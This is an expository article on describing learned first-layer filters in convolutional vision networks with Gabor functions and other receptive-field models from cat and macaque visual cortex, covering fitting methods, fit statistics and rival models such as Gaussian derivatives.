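# Describing learned first-layer filters in vision networks with classical receptive-field models

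## What are the classical receptive-field models, and why apply them to learned filters?

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the object in the image. Each layer consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is usually right. The first layer acts directly on the pixels. After training on photographs, its weights tend to form small striped patches at different angles. These look much like patterns that physiologists had mapped decades earlier in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

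Physiologists call such a pattern a receptive field. It consists of the part of the image that affects a cell and the positive or negative weights that describe the effect. They already had mathematical models of these fields when vision networks were developed, and researchers applied the models to the networks' learned filters. The best-known model is the Gabor function, a wave that fades out with distance from its centre. Calling a learned filter "Gabor-like" can describe how it looks, or it can begin a claim about how brains and machines see, which needs far more evidence.

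### From pixels to a feature map

A filter, or kernel, is a small array of weights. The layer lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and does the same again, until it has covered the image. Neural-network researchers call this operation convolution. (In signal processing, convolution also flips the filter first. Networks usually skip the flip and keep the name.)

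Suppose a greyscale image is three pixels high and six wide, and every row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so the left half is dark and the right half is bright. A three-by-three filter has the weights −1, 0, 1 in every row. Over the first three columns, every pixel is 0, so the weighted sum is 0. One column to the right, each row of the patch is 0, 0, 1 and contributes 1, for a sum of 3. The next position also gives 3. At the last position, every pixel is 1, so the negative and positive weights cancel and the sum is 0.

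Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. It makes no difference to the image above, but it does if the bright half is on the left:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left, bright right: sum | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bright left, dark right: sum | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
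| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stride is the distance the filter moves between positions. It is one pixel here, and a stride of two would keep only positions 1 and 3. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so a three-by-three filter has 27 weights, and the layer sums the products over all three channels. Each filter produces a grid of outputs called a feature map, and these maps are the channels of the next layer's input. Real layers usually add a constant to each sum before the ReLU, but the example omits this constant.

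This filter is crude but already selective. It responds to a vertical edge but gives zero for a horizontal one, because every row of pixels is then uniform and the products from each row's two outer pixels cancel. Uniform lighting also gives zero. After the ReLU, the filter responds to only one polarity of edge, so a layer that needs both polarities needs a second filter with the signs reversed.

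### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, found much the same selectivity in living cells. They recorded from single cells in V1 of anaesthetised cats while shining small spots of light on the retina. They marked a place as excitatory if light there raised the cell's firing, and as inhibitory if light suppressed the firing or set off a burst when it went out. One map showed an upright inhibitory strip, one degree of visual angle wide and four long, with an excitatory area on either side. Another cell responded strongly to an upright slit of light and not at all to the same slit laid horizontally. For most cells, a spot that covered the whole receptive field had no effect, just as even lighting gives zero in the toy filter.

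Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex". A simple cell met four conditions: its field had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions; the effects of light summed within a region; the two kinds of region opposed each other; and the cell's responses to other shapes could be predicted, at least qualitatively, from the map of regions. The boundaries between regions were straight and parallel, unlike the concentric fields of cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate body (the relay between retina and cortex). Tilting a slit of light by 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

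Complex cells were just as selective for orientation but much less selective for position. One fired vigorously at a horizontal black bar anywhere in a field five degrees across, but stopped when the bar was tilted by more than ten degrees. Maps made with small spots did not predict these responses, and often the spots produced no usable map. The usual definition adds that a complex cell tolerates reversals of polarity as well as shifts in position, which fits some of the original cells better than others. One responded to a vertical edge almost anywhere in a field 16 degrees long, but swapping the edge's bright and dark sides turned excitation into inhibition.

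Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell probably collects the outputs of several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions, as Lindsay (2020) recounts in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*.

### The Gabor function

The standard model of a simple cell's receptive field multiplies a sinusoidal grating by a Gaussian envelope, the bell-shaped curve of statistics spread over two dimensions:

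$$g(x,y) = A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \varphi)$$

$$x' = (x-x_0)\cos\theta + (y-y_0)\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -(x-x_0)\sin\theta + (y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

The second line moves the origin to the centre of the pattern and rotates the axes, so that $x'$ runs across the bars of the grating and $y'$ runs along them. The model has eight parameters.

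| Parameter | What it does |
|---|---|
| $A$, amplitude | Scales all the weights up or down |
| $x_0$ and $y_0$, centre | Move the whole pattern sideways and up or down |
| $\sigma_x$, width across the bars | Sets how many bars show before the pattern fades |
| $\sigma_y$, width along the bars | Sets how long the bars are; longer bars give sharper selectivity for orientation |
| $\theta$, orientation | Turns the pattern; at $\theta = 0$ the bars stand upright |
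| $f$, frequency | Sets the number of cycles per pixel; each bar is $1/(2f)$ pixels wide |
| $\varphi$, phase | Slides the bars underneath a stationary envelope |

Phase, the least familiar of these parameters, determines how the positive and negative bars are arranged around the centre. At $\varphi = 0$, a positive bar sits in the middle with a negative bar on each side. At 90 degrees in either direction, the centre falls on the boundary between a positive and a negative bar, and the function becomes an edge detector. Intermediate phases give lopsided flanks. Hubel and Wiesel had seen all of these arrangements in simple cells. Of the 116 cells whose fields they could sort by arrangement, 40 had a narrow centre with symmetrical flanks, 38 had a narrow centre with asymmetrical flanks, and 17 had only two regions, side by side. Changing the phase of a Gabor function reproduces at least the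 general arrangement of all three groups. The remaining 21, with a broad centre between narrow, concentrated flanks, fit less well, because a Gabor function's bars are all equally wide and fade with distance from the middle.

The toy filter is a Gabor function sampled at nine points, with $\theta = 0$, $f = 1/4$ and $\varphi = -90$ degrees. The function is centred on the middle pixel, and its envelope is wide enough to be practically flat over three pixels, so every row comes out as −1, 0, 1.

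*A metric model for the functional architecture of the visual cortex* (2018) shows a receptive field measured in cat V1 next to its best-fitting Gabor function. The usual model for complex cells is the energy model, which squares the outputs of a quadrature pair and adds the results. A quadrature pair is two filters with the same orientation, frequency and envelope, but with phases 90 degrees apart.

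### How the likeness became a commonplace

Designers of cortex-inspired vision systems used to specify Gabor filters by hand. *A General Framework for Development of the Cortex-like Visual Object Recognition System* (2011) is a late example. Its model of V1 has seven-by-seven-pixel receptive fields at a single scale and four fixed orientations, 45 degrees apart.

In AlexNet, the network that made learned filters of this kind famous, training determined what the filters looked like. Each hidden neuron in a convolutional network applies the same localised linear filter to the input (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, the journal reprint of the same paper). Its first layer has 96 filters,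 each 11 pixels square over three colour channels, applied with a stride of four. Their weights started out random. After training, the filters show oriented edges and bars of various sizes, along with blobs, when plotted as small colour images.

Lindsay traces the architecture back to V1 through the Neocognitron, a model that Kunihiko Fukushima built in 1980 with "S-cells" and "C-cells" named after simple and complex cells. Local filters repeated across the image therefore resemble cortex by design. People found the stripes in the learned filters interesting because nobody had designed that resemblance into the network.

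Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) reported in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on natural images all tend to learn first-layer features resembling Gabor filters or colour blobs. They wrote that the pattern was so common that any other result made people suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. They also cited work from 2009 and 2011 in which networks learned the same kinds of filter from unlabelled images, so the pattern did not depend on training a network to name objects.

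### Estimated fields and known weights

A physiologist has to infer a cell's weights from its firing, which is sparse and irregular. The cells in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 experiments fired roughly 0.1 to 10 times a second when the stimulus was not changing, and the outer borders of their receptive fields were often hard to see. Most cells varied somewhat in their responses to identical stimuli. In the 1962 series, Hubel and Wiesel did not fully map 117 of the 233 simple cells because they had studied those cells mainly with moving stimuli.

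Later experimenters showed cells random flicker, known as white noise, and reconstructed the receptive field from the responses. This method can characterise a cell's responses completely only if the cell is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted light as the toy filter does before its ReLU. Lindeberg (2013), in *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, and Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models*, both state this condition. The 2025 paper also points to newer methods for cells that may not be linear, which use deep networks to help design the stimuli.

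Fitting a Gabor function helps to find the receptive field in noisy data like these. Its eight parameters cannot fit every random bump in the map, so if the true field is close to a Gabor function, the fitted curve may well be closer to the true field than the raw measurements are.

In a network there is nothing to find. Anyone with the file can read the first-layer weights exactly, and a fit only summarises them. This changes the meaning of a misfit. Suppose the best Gabor function accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in a map. If the map came from a neuron, the missing tenth may be noise in the recording, and a better model might be chasing nothing. If it came from a network, the missing tenth consists of real weights that multiply real pixels every time the network runs. (Or the fitting routine missed the best Gabor function, which is a separate worry.)

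Researchers apply these models to learned filters mostly to describe them compactly and compare them. An 11-by-11 filter has 121 weights in each channel, and two such arrays are hard to compare by eye. Once each filter has an orientation and a frequency, a researcher can sort and count the filters, then compare the counts with those from another network or from recorded cells. The models shorten the description less for smaller filters, since eight parameters are barely fewer than the nine weights of a three-by-three filter.

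### Five claims a good fit might support

People draw at least five conclusions from a good fit, and these are easy to confuse. The list below runs roughly from the most modest to the most ambitious.

1. The Gabor function summarises the filter's shape. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) relies on this when it approximates first-layer filters by Gabor functions in order to give each one a position and an orientation. Goodness of fit bears directly on the claim, one filter at a time. Whether a whole layer fits is another question. That analysis kept the 48 filters that correlated best with their Gabor functions, and an added pre-filtering stage had already kept blob-like filters out of the layer.

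2. It predicts the unit's responses. For a simple cell this was part of the definition, the fourth of Hubel and Wiesel's conditions. For a network unit it might seem to follow from the shape, but small errors in the weights can add up. Suppose a fitted version of the toy filter comes out 0.1 too high at every pixel, so that its rows read −0.9, 0.1, 1.1. It still accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the weights. Yet on a blank, evenly bright patch it gives 0.9 where the original gives 0, almost a third of the original's response to an edge. How much an error matters depends on the images as well as on its size.

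3. It preserves the filter's role in the network. The natural check is a replacement test: swap the learned filters for the fitted ones and measure what happens. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) offers evidence of a neighbouring kind. Networks whose early filters had to be Gabor functions throughout training came close to standard accuracy on several datasets and sometimes beat it. That is encouraging, but their later layers had the whole of training to adapt to those filters. Such adaptation can go a long way: when Yosinski and colleagues kept a trained first layer frozen, reset everything above it and retrained, the network did as well as before. A network whose filters change after training gets no such chance.

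4. It explains why the network learned the filter. Here the fit itself contributes little, since a formula for a shape is not an account of what produced it. The better clue is that similar filters appear under different training objectives, which suggests a cause that those objectives share, perhaps the photographs themselves.

5. It shows that the network resembles the visual cortex. Lindsay draws a cautious version of this conclusion, counting Gabor-like first-layer filters among the findings that support a match between the processing steps of networks and those of the brain's object-recognition pathway. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) compares the two more directly, setting the first-layer filters of three models beside receptive fields from macaque V1. All three had learned fairly diverse oriented filters at several scales,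 and by inspection none captured the real fields perfectly. The comparison also covers how phases are distributed across the whole set of filters, which no single fit can reveal. A layer of perfect Gabor functions that all pointed the same way would fit superbly and look nothing like the cat's cortex, where Hubel and Wiesel found no sign that any one orientation was more common than the rest.

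## How is a Gabor function fitted to a learned filter?

Fitting a Gabor function means searching for the eight parameter values that bring it closest to a filter's weights. Standard software does the search. The researcher needs to take more care in choosing which filters to fit, how to reduce the three colour channels to one, where to start the search, and which fits to discard. A published goodness of fit depends on all of these choices.

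### Preparing the filters

The simplest choice is to fit every filter in the layer. Tanaka and Nakamura (2013), in *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons*, did this for 400 filters of 20 by 20 pixels, which their model of V1 had learned from photographs. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, fitted receptive fields from a simulated network and from macaque V1, but left out fields with substantial weight along the edge of the patch because these were probably only partly visible. Leaving these out seems sensible, but any percentage computed afterwards describes only the remaining fields, so a reader needs to know how many there were at the start.

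A Gabor function has one value at each pixel, while a filter for colour images has three. This problem does not arise in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, where the network learned from greyscale copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For colour filters, the quickest solution is to average the three channels, but this discards contrast between colours. Fitting each channel separately keeps that contrast but takes 24 parameters. A compromise is to find the spatial pattern and the mixture of red, green and blue whose product comes closest to all the weights. (This product is the first component of the singular value decomposition of the filter, written as a matrix with one row per channel.) The share of the squared weights that the product captures shows how much the reduction has lost.

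### The search

Write $w_i$ for the learned weight at pixel $i$ and $g_i$ for the value of the Gabor function there. The usual quantity to minimise is the squared error:

$$E=\sum_i (w_i-g_i)^2$$

Amplitude and phase are easy to find, because of a school identity:

$$A\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)=a\cos(2\pi f x')+b\sin(2\pi f x'), \qquad a=A\cos\varphi,\quad b=-A\sin\varphi$$

For any given values of the other six parameters, linear regression gives the best $a$ and $b$ in one step, and these determine $A$ and $\varphi$. The search therefore only has to cover the centre, the two widths, the orientation and the frequency.

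A search routine starts with one set of values and keeps adjusting them to lower the error until no small change helps. If the starting values are bad, it can stop at a poor fit. For example, if the filter's bars are vertical and the search starts with horizontal ones, the two patterns have almost nothing in common, so the best amplitude is close to zero. At that amplitude, turning the bars slightly hardly changes the error, so the routine may stop there and return a nearly blank patch.

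The filter can supply better starting values. Its Fourier transform, which breaks it down into gratings, gives an orientation and a frequency, and the place where the large weights cluster gives a centre. It is still safer to repeat the search from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest error. Klimmasch, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used 150 random starts in *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions*. In *Diversity priors for learning early visual features*, Xiong, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues (2015) used the Nelder–Mead method, which compares errors at a handful of points without calculating slopes. They called their fitting "not very reliable" and dropped the poorly fitted receptive fields.

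*Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* fits Gabor functions with `curve_fit`, a routine in the Python library SciPy. The routine runs one search per call and starts every parameter at 1 unless the user supplies other values. The paper doesn't give its starting values, so some of its poorer fits may be due to the search missing better parameters rather than a Gabor function being a poor description of the filter.

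Different parameter values can also describe the same function. The function stays the same if the pattern is turned by 180 degrees and the sign of the phase is reversed, or if the sign of the amplitude is reversed and 180 degrees is added to the phase. Because filters are sampled at whole pixels, different frequencies can also give the same weights. For upright bars centred on a pixel, a frequency of 0.75 cycles per pixel gives the same weights as 0.25 with the sign of the phase reversed. Two identical filters can therefore appear to point in opposite directions unless researchers restrict the parameter ranges before comparing them, for instance to positive amplitudes, orientations from 0 to 180 degrees and frequencies up to 0.5.

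### R² and correlation

R² compares the squared error with the variation in the weights, where $\bar w$ is the average weight:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (w_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2}$$

A perfect fit scores 1. A score of 0 means that the fit does no better than replacing every weight by the average. The other common measure is Pearson's correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}}$$

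Correlation measures how closely the weights and the fitted values rise and fall together. It stays the same if every fitted value doubles or increases by the same amount. When every fitted weight for the toy filter is 0.1 too high, the correlation is still exactly 1, while R² is 0.985.

R² equals the squared correlation if the function has a free amplitude and a free offset and the search has found the minimum. The eight-parameter Gabor function has no offset (Tanaka and Nakamura added one as a ninth parameter). But the weights of oriented filters often sum to nearly zero, and the squared correlation is then a good approximation of R².

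The journal version of *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* reports a mean correlation of 0.89 between its 64 first-layer filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, and their Gabor functions. A correlation of 0.89 leaves about 21 per cent of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.89² ≈ 0.21). A typical error is therefore nearly half as large as a typical weight's distance from the average (√0.21 ≈ 0.46).

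The mean correlation also doesn't show how much the fit varies between filters. If half the filters had correlations of 0.98 and the other half 0.80, the mean would still be 0.89, but the Gabor function would miss 4 per cent of the variance in the first half and 36 per cent in the second.

### Keeping the best 48

The 48 best-fitting filters used in the later analysis come from an earlier preprint of *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, which had the same layer arrangement but a different training schedule. Their mean correlation was 0.93. The journal version reports no such selection, so the figure of 0.89 does not describe the selected filters.

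Dropping the worst quarter of the filters necessarily raises the mean. It also removes 44 per cent of the filter pairs from the later analysis of lateral connections, which are learned weights through which the output of one first-layer filter affects the output of another at nearby positions. The network has a set of these weights for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of its 64 filters, and keeping 48 filters leaves 2,304 pairs.

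The preprint used the fitted positions and orientations as coordinates and found that the connections traced smooth curves, much like those along which edges line up in photographs. This finding applies only to the filters that Gabor functions describe well, and the other 16 might be connected differently.

The journal version found the same kind of curves without reporting a selection, which suggests that the selection did not create the curves, though the training also differed. A drawback of keeping every filter is that the fitting routine assigns an orientation even to those the paper describes as complex shapes, neither Gaussian nor Gabor-like, and the analysis treats that orientation like any other. It would be useful to compare the results for one network with and without the 16 filters.

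### Acceptance rules

Researchers who reject bad fits have used very different criteria. In *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023) counted a field as well fitted if its correlation with its Gabor function was above 0.4. The table compares that rule with two others.

| Study | What they fitted | Rule for accepting a fit | Misfit the rule allows |
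|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | Fields of units beyond the first stage, estimated from responses to noise | Correlation above 0.4 | Up to 84% of the variance |
| Klimmasch and colleagues | Learned patterns of 8 × 8 pixels for one eye | Summed squared error of at most 0.2, after 150 random starts | 20% of the squared weights if these sum to 1 |
| Tanaka and Nakamura | Learned filters of 20 × 20 pixels | Squared error below 10% of the squared weights | Up to 10% of the squared weights |

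A filter with a correlation of 0.89 would easily pass the first rule, be borderline under the second, and fail the third by a wide margin.

Singer and colleagues had some reason to use a low threshold. They estimated their fields from 100,000 responses to random noise, as a physiologist might, and errors in an estimate lower its correlation with even the right function. They also used the threshold only to help decide which units to count as similar to simple cells. When the weights are known, there is no estimation error to allow for, and a fit that misses 84 per cent of their variance hardly describes the filter.

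The threshold of 0.2 is hard to interpret because it is an absolute amount. Klimmasch and colleagues modelled vision with two eyes, so each learned pattern has a left half and a right half. During training, they scaled the whole pattern so that its squared weights added up to 1. If they also scaled each half to 1 before fitting it, the threshold allows a misfit of 20 per cent. If the halves kept their original scale and shared the total equally, it allows 40 per cent. In that second case, a half with almost no weight would pass with nearly any pattern. Stating the threshold as a proportion would avoid this ambiguity.

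Nearly all the filters passed in both of these studies. Klimmasch and colleagues accepted 98 per cent of their fields overall, and more than 96 per cent of those from the model with normal vision. Their training started from random Gabor functions, but they report that starting from white noise can also produce the results. Tanaka and Nakamura had the strictest rule in the table and the highest pass rate, 398 filters out of 400, so a high pass rate can evidently come from very regular filters as well as from a lenient rule.

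Fits to recorded cells failed much more often. The fitting routine of Zylberberg and colleagues converged for 116 of 250 fields from macaque V1, or 46 per cent, and for 299 fields from their network of 1,536 units. When they plotted the lengths and widths of the fitted envelopes, the model's fields covered the whole range of the macaque fields. This is decent evidence that the model matches the 116 fitted macaque fields, but the plot cannot show whether it also matches the other 134, which may well include the least Gabor-like ones.

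### Parameters and weights

A function with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything, so a good fit means more when the function has few parameters relative to the number of weights in the filter.

A linear model illustrates what the ratio means. A linear model with eight parameters, fitted to a filter whose weights are white noise (independent random numbers), will on average reproduce a share of the summed squared weights equal to eight divided by the number of weights.

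| Filter | Weights in one channel | Share of white noise that eight linear parameters reproduce | Corresponding correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 9 | 89% | 0.94 |
| 7×7 | 49 | 16% | 0.40 |
| 11×11 | 121 | 7% | 0.26 |

The Gabor function is nonlinear in six of its parameters, so these figures are only a guide. By this estimate, a 3×3 patch of pure noise would correlate with its fit at 0.94, which is higher than the average for the trained 7×7 filters. We therefore learn almost nothing about a 3×3 filter from a good fit. Adding the offset that Tanaka and Nakamura included would give the function as many parameters as a 3×3 filter has weights. Their filters had 400 weights each, so their fits were a meaningful test of whether the filters resembled Gabor functions.

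The table also gives 0.40 for a 7×7 filter, the same as the threshold used by Singer and colleagues. Their fields were larger, up to 41×41 pixels in the second stage and larger still in later stages, so chance alone would not produce a fit that good. Using their threshold for a 7×7 layer would mean accepting fits about as good as fits to noise.

### Noise as a control

White noise is too easy a comparison for judging how well a Gabor function fits a learned filter. Neighbouring weights in a trained filter tend to be similar, so the 49 weights of a 7×7 filter contain fewer than 49 independent pieces of information. If white noise is blurred until a 7×7 patch has room for only one or two changes from bright to dark, many patches will have one bright side and one dark side, or a bright blob near the middle. A Gabor function fits both of these untrained patterns well.

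A fair control therefore uses noise as smooth as the filters. One way to make it is to blur white noise until neighbouring values correlate as strongly as neighbouring weights in the trained layer. Another is to split a learned filter into gratings with a Fourier transform, keep each grating's strength and shift its position at random. Blurred noise has no systematic orientation, whereas the shifted version keeps the filter's orientation and frequency, so it tests only whether the filter's arrangement of bars makes a Gabor function fit better. Either kind of noise should be fitted with the same procedure, starting points and acceptance rule as the filters. If Gabor fits to smooth noise had a mean correlation of 0.75 with the noise, a mean of 0.89 for the trained filters would look much less impressive than it does alone.

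Singer and colleagues also fitted Gabor functions to the units of a control model with shuffled weights. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but probably destroys most of their smoothness, which makes it easier for the learned filters to get better fits than the control.

A statistically significant correlation between a filter and its fitted Gabor function is weak evidence that the fit is good. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* reports that every such correlation was significant, with p below 0.001. For 49 independent pairs of numbers, any correlation above about 0.46 reaches that level. But the standard test assumes that neither set of numbers was adjusted to match the other, whereas fitting adjusts the Gabor function to match the filter. The test also treats neighbouring pixels as independent.

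### Parameters that the fit cannot pin down

Even an excellent fit can leave a parameter undetermined. Take two Gabor functions with a phase of 90 degrees and an envelope width $\sigma_x$ of 1 pixel. One has a frequency of 0.05 cycles per pixel and the other 0.10, so their bars are 10 and 5 pixels wide. The envelope has almost vanished 3 pixels from the centre, and all that remains of either grating is one positive side and one negative side. With the amplitude of the slower one raised by a factor of 1.86, the weights on one side have these sizes:

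| Pixels from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 0.10, amplitude 1 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.129 | 0.011 |
| Frequency 0.05, amplitude 1.86 | 0 | 0.348 | 0.148 | 0.017 |

The values on the other side have the same magnitudes and the opposite sign. The two functions correlate at about 0.998, so replacing one with the other loses less than half a per cent of the variance. If the best fit to a real filter leaves 21 per cent of the variance unexplained, a difference that small is no reason to prefer either frequency.

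The trouble comes from the sine function, which is nearly a straight line close to zero. Apart from its sign, each of these functions is

$$A\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma_x^2}\sin(2\pi f x)\;\approx\; 2\pi A f\,x\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma_x^2}$$

On the right, amplitude and frequency appear only as a product. Halve one and double the other, and the weights barely change. (The shape on the right is also a first Gaussian derivative, one of the Gabor function's rivals.)

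A wider envelope makes the frequencies easier to distinguish. At a width of 3 pixels, in a filter large enough to hold the pattern, Gabor functions with the same two frequencies correlate at only 0.88. How well a fit can determine the frequency depends on the product $\sigma_x f$, the number of cycles in one envelope width. Zylberberg et al. and Xiong et al. both report this product for their fields. When it is as low as 0.05 or 0.10, the fitted frequency is unreliable.

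The fitted frequency is also a poor guide to what the filter responds to. Across gratings of every frequency, one of the two narrow filters responds most strongly at about 0.16 cycles per pixel and the other at about 0.17. These preferred frequencies differ by about 5 per cent, but the fitted frequencies differ by a factor of two, and neither is close to its filter's preferred frequency. The preferred frequency is therefore safer for comparing layers, or a layer with recorded cells, and it can be computed directly from the Fourier transform of the weights, without any fit.

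Similarly, different pairs of centre and phase can describe almost the same filter. If an envelope 2 pixels wide moves half a pixel sideways over fixed upright bars at 0.25 cycles per pixel, the phase measured from the new centre changes by 45 degrees, yet the old and new weights correlate at about 0.99 across a row of seven pixels. This affects the analysis of lateral connections, because both versions of *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* use the fitted phase to sort the filters into odd and even groups, which they analyse separately. A filter is odd if its phase is between 45 and 135 degrees, positive or negative, and even otherwise. Most of the filters have high frequencies. At 0.25 cycles per pixel, an error of half a pixel in the centre moves a perfectly even filter to the boundary, and a filter that starts closer to the boundary can end up in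 the wrong group.

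## Is the Gabor function the right shape, or do other functions fit as well?

Fitting a Gabor function to a filter does not show whether another kind of function would fit as well. Researchers first chose Gabor functions because of recordings from cells and a mathematical argument about efficiency. The recordings are good evidence about cells, but at least one other function is also consistent with them, and the mathematical argument is weaker. On a grid as small as 7×7, the candidate functions can be almost impossible to tell apart.

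### The evidence from cells

In 1980 Marčelja proposed that the receptive fields of simple cells resemble functions from Dennis Gabor's theory of communication, and Daugman extended the idea to two dimensions in 1985. Jones and Palmer (1987) tested Daugman's version. They mapped each simple cell's responses across space, separately measured its responses across spatial frequencies, and fitted a Gabor function to each set of data. When they subtracted the fit from the spatial map, the remainder had no spatial structure and looked statistically like random error. They could not test the frequency data as rigorously, but its errors were also small and unstructured. Most parameters were similar in both fits, as they should be if the cells add up light linearly. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* replots 25 cat cells from one of Jones and Palmer's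 tables, which gives an idea of the scale.

Random residuals are about the best a model can achieve on noisy data. But noisier recordings can hide larger misfits, and a different function might have left residuals that were just as random.

Jones and Palmer also found that the phases were spread evenly. In 1986, Field and Tolhurst had similarly found that Gabor functions fitted their 46 cat simple cells well and that the cells did not fall into separate even and odd classes. These results favour the Gabor function, whose phase can take any value, over rivals that come only in even and odd versions. Macaques may be different, since later recordings from their V1 showed fields clustering around the even and odd shapes. More recently, Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, found that Gabor functions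 fitted most of their spatial receptive fields from cats well.

Few of these experiments set one model against another. Webster and De Valois (1985), in *Relationship between spatial-frequency and orientation tuning of striate-cortex cells*, did so with gratings. They asked whether a cell's preferred frequency changes when the grating is tilted away from the cell's preferred orientation, and the candidate models give different answers:

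- Hubel and Wiesel had suggested that a simple cell gets its input from a row of concentric fields. A long field of this kind should prefer much lower frequencies when the grating is tilted. If a concentric field is stretched to three times its width, for example, its preferred frequency falls by 42 per cent at a tilt of 30 degrees.
- For a Gabor function with a circular envelope, the preferred frequency falls roughly with the cosine of the tilt, or by about 13 per cent at 30 degrees.
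- For a derivative of a circular Gaussian, it does not change at all.

Webster and De Valois obtained complete data from 24 cat cells, 14 simple and 10 complex, at more than an hour per cell. Most cells preferred somewhat lower frequencies when the grating was tilted. In the most extreme cell, a 15-degree tilt halved the preferred frequency. In all but a few cells, however, the change was smaller than predicted by the model that uses a row of concentric fields. Webster and De Valois concluded that the fields were closer to a Gabor function or a Gaussian derivative, but did not choose between the two. Choosing would have been hard because lengthening the envelope makes the preferred frequency fall further in both models.

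### Is the Gabor function optimal?

The mathematical argument concerns a trade-off. A filter that covers a small part of the image gives precise information about position, but it responds to a wide range of frequencies. A filter that responds to a narrow range of frequencies has to be large. Let $\Delta x$ be the standard deviation of the filter's squared weights across position, and $\Delta f$ the standard deviation of its squared Fourier amplitudes across frequency. Then for any filter

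$$\Delta x\,\Delta f \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4\pi}$$

Gabor's functions reach this minimum exactly, and Daugman proved the equivalent result in two dimensions. Jones and Palmer took their fits as a sign that evolution had produced an optimal way to sample images. Field (1987), however, wrote that Gabor's approach gave no further insight into why cortical cells might behave this way.

Stork and Wilson (1990), in *Do Gabor functions provide appropriate descriptions of visual cortical receptive fields?*, questioned the whole case for Gabor functions. One difficulty is that the functions that reach the minimum are complex-valued:

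$$e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{2\pi i f x} = e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\cos(2\pi f x) + i\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\sin(2\pi f x)$$

The weights of a cell or a network filter are real numbers. The two terms on the right are an even and an odd Gabor function, which form a quadrature pair. The theorem applies to the pair, so neither function has to be optimal by itself.

Whether a single real filter is optimal depends on how one measures its spread in frequency. A real grating contains a positive and a negative frequency in equal amounts. The spread includes the gap between them if both are counted, but not if only the positive frequency is. The table gives the product $\Delta x\,\Delta f$ for three odd filters, measured both ways, as a multiple of $1/4\pi$.

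| Odd filter | Counting both frequencies | Counting positive frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| First Gaussian derivative | 3.00 | 1.17 |
| Gabor function, a quarter of a cycle per envelope width | 3.05 | 1.08 |
| Gabor function, half a cycle per envelope width | 4.56 | 1.00 |

The order reverses from one column to the other. When positive and negative frequencies both count, the first Gaussian derivative is the best odd real filter, and adding cycles to a Gabor function makes it worse. The best even filter by that measure is a plain Gaussian bump with no bars, which would be a strange ideal for a cell that detects edges. Counting only positive frequencies seems fairer to a filter with several bars, but the theorem doesn't determine which measure to use. The argument matters even less for a learned filter, since ordinary training rewards correct outputs, not compactness in space and frequency.

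### The rival formulas

Gaussian derivatives are the most serious rival. In one dimension, the first two are

$$-\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{x^2-\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The first has one positive and one negative bar, like an edge detector. The second has a central bar with a flank of the opposite sign on each side. In two dimensions, *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* models simple cells by differentiating a Gaussian $g$, which may be elongated, $m$ times in the direction $\alpha$:

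$$h(x,y) = \left(\cos\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\right)^{m} g(x,y)$$

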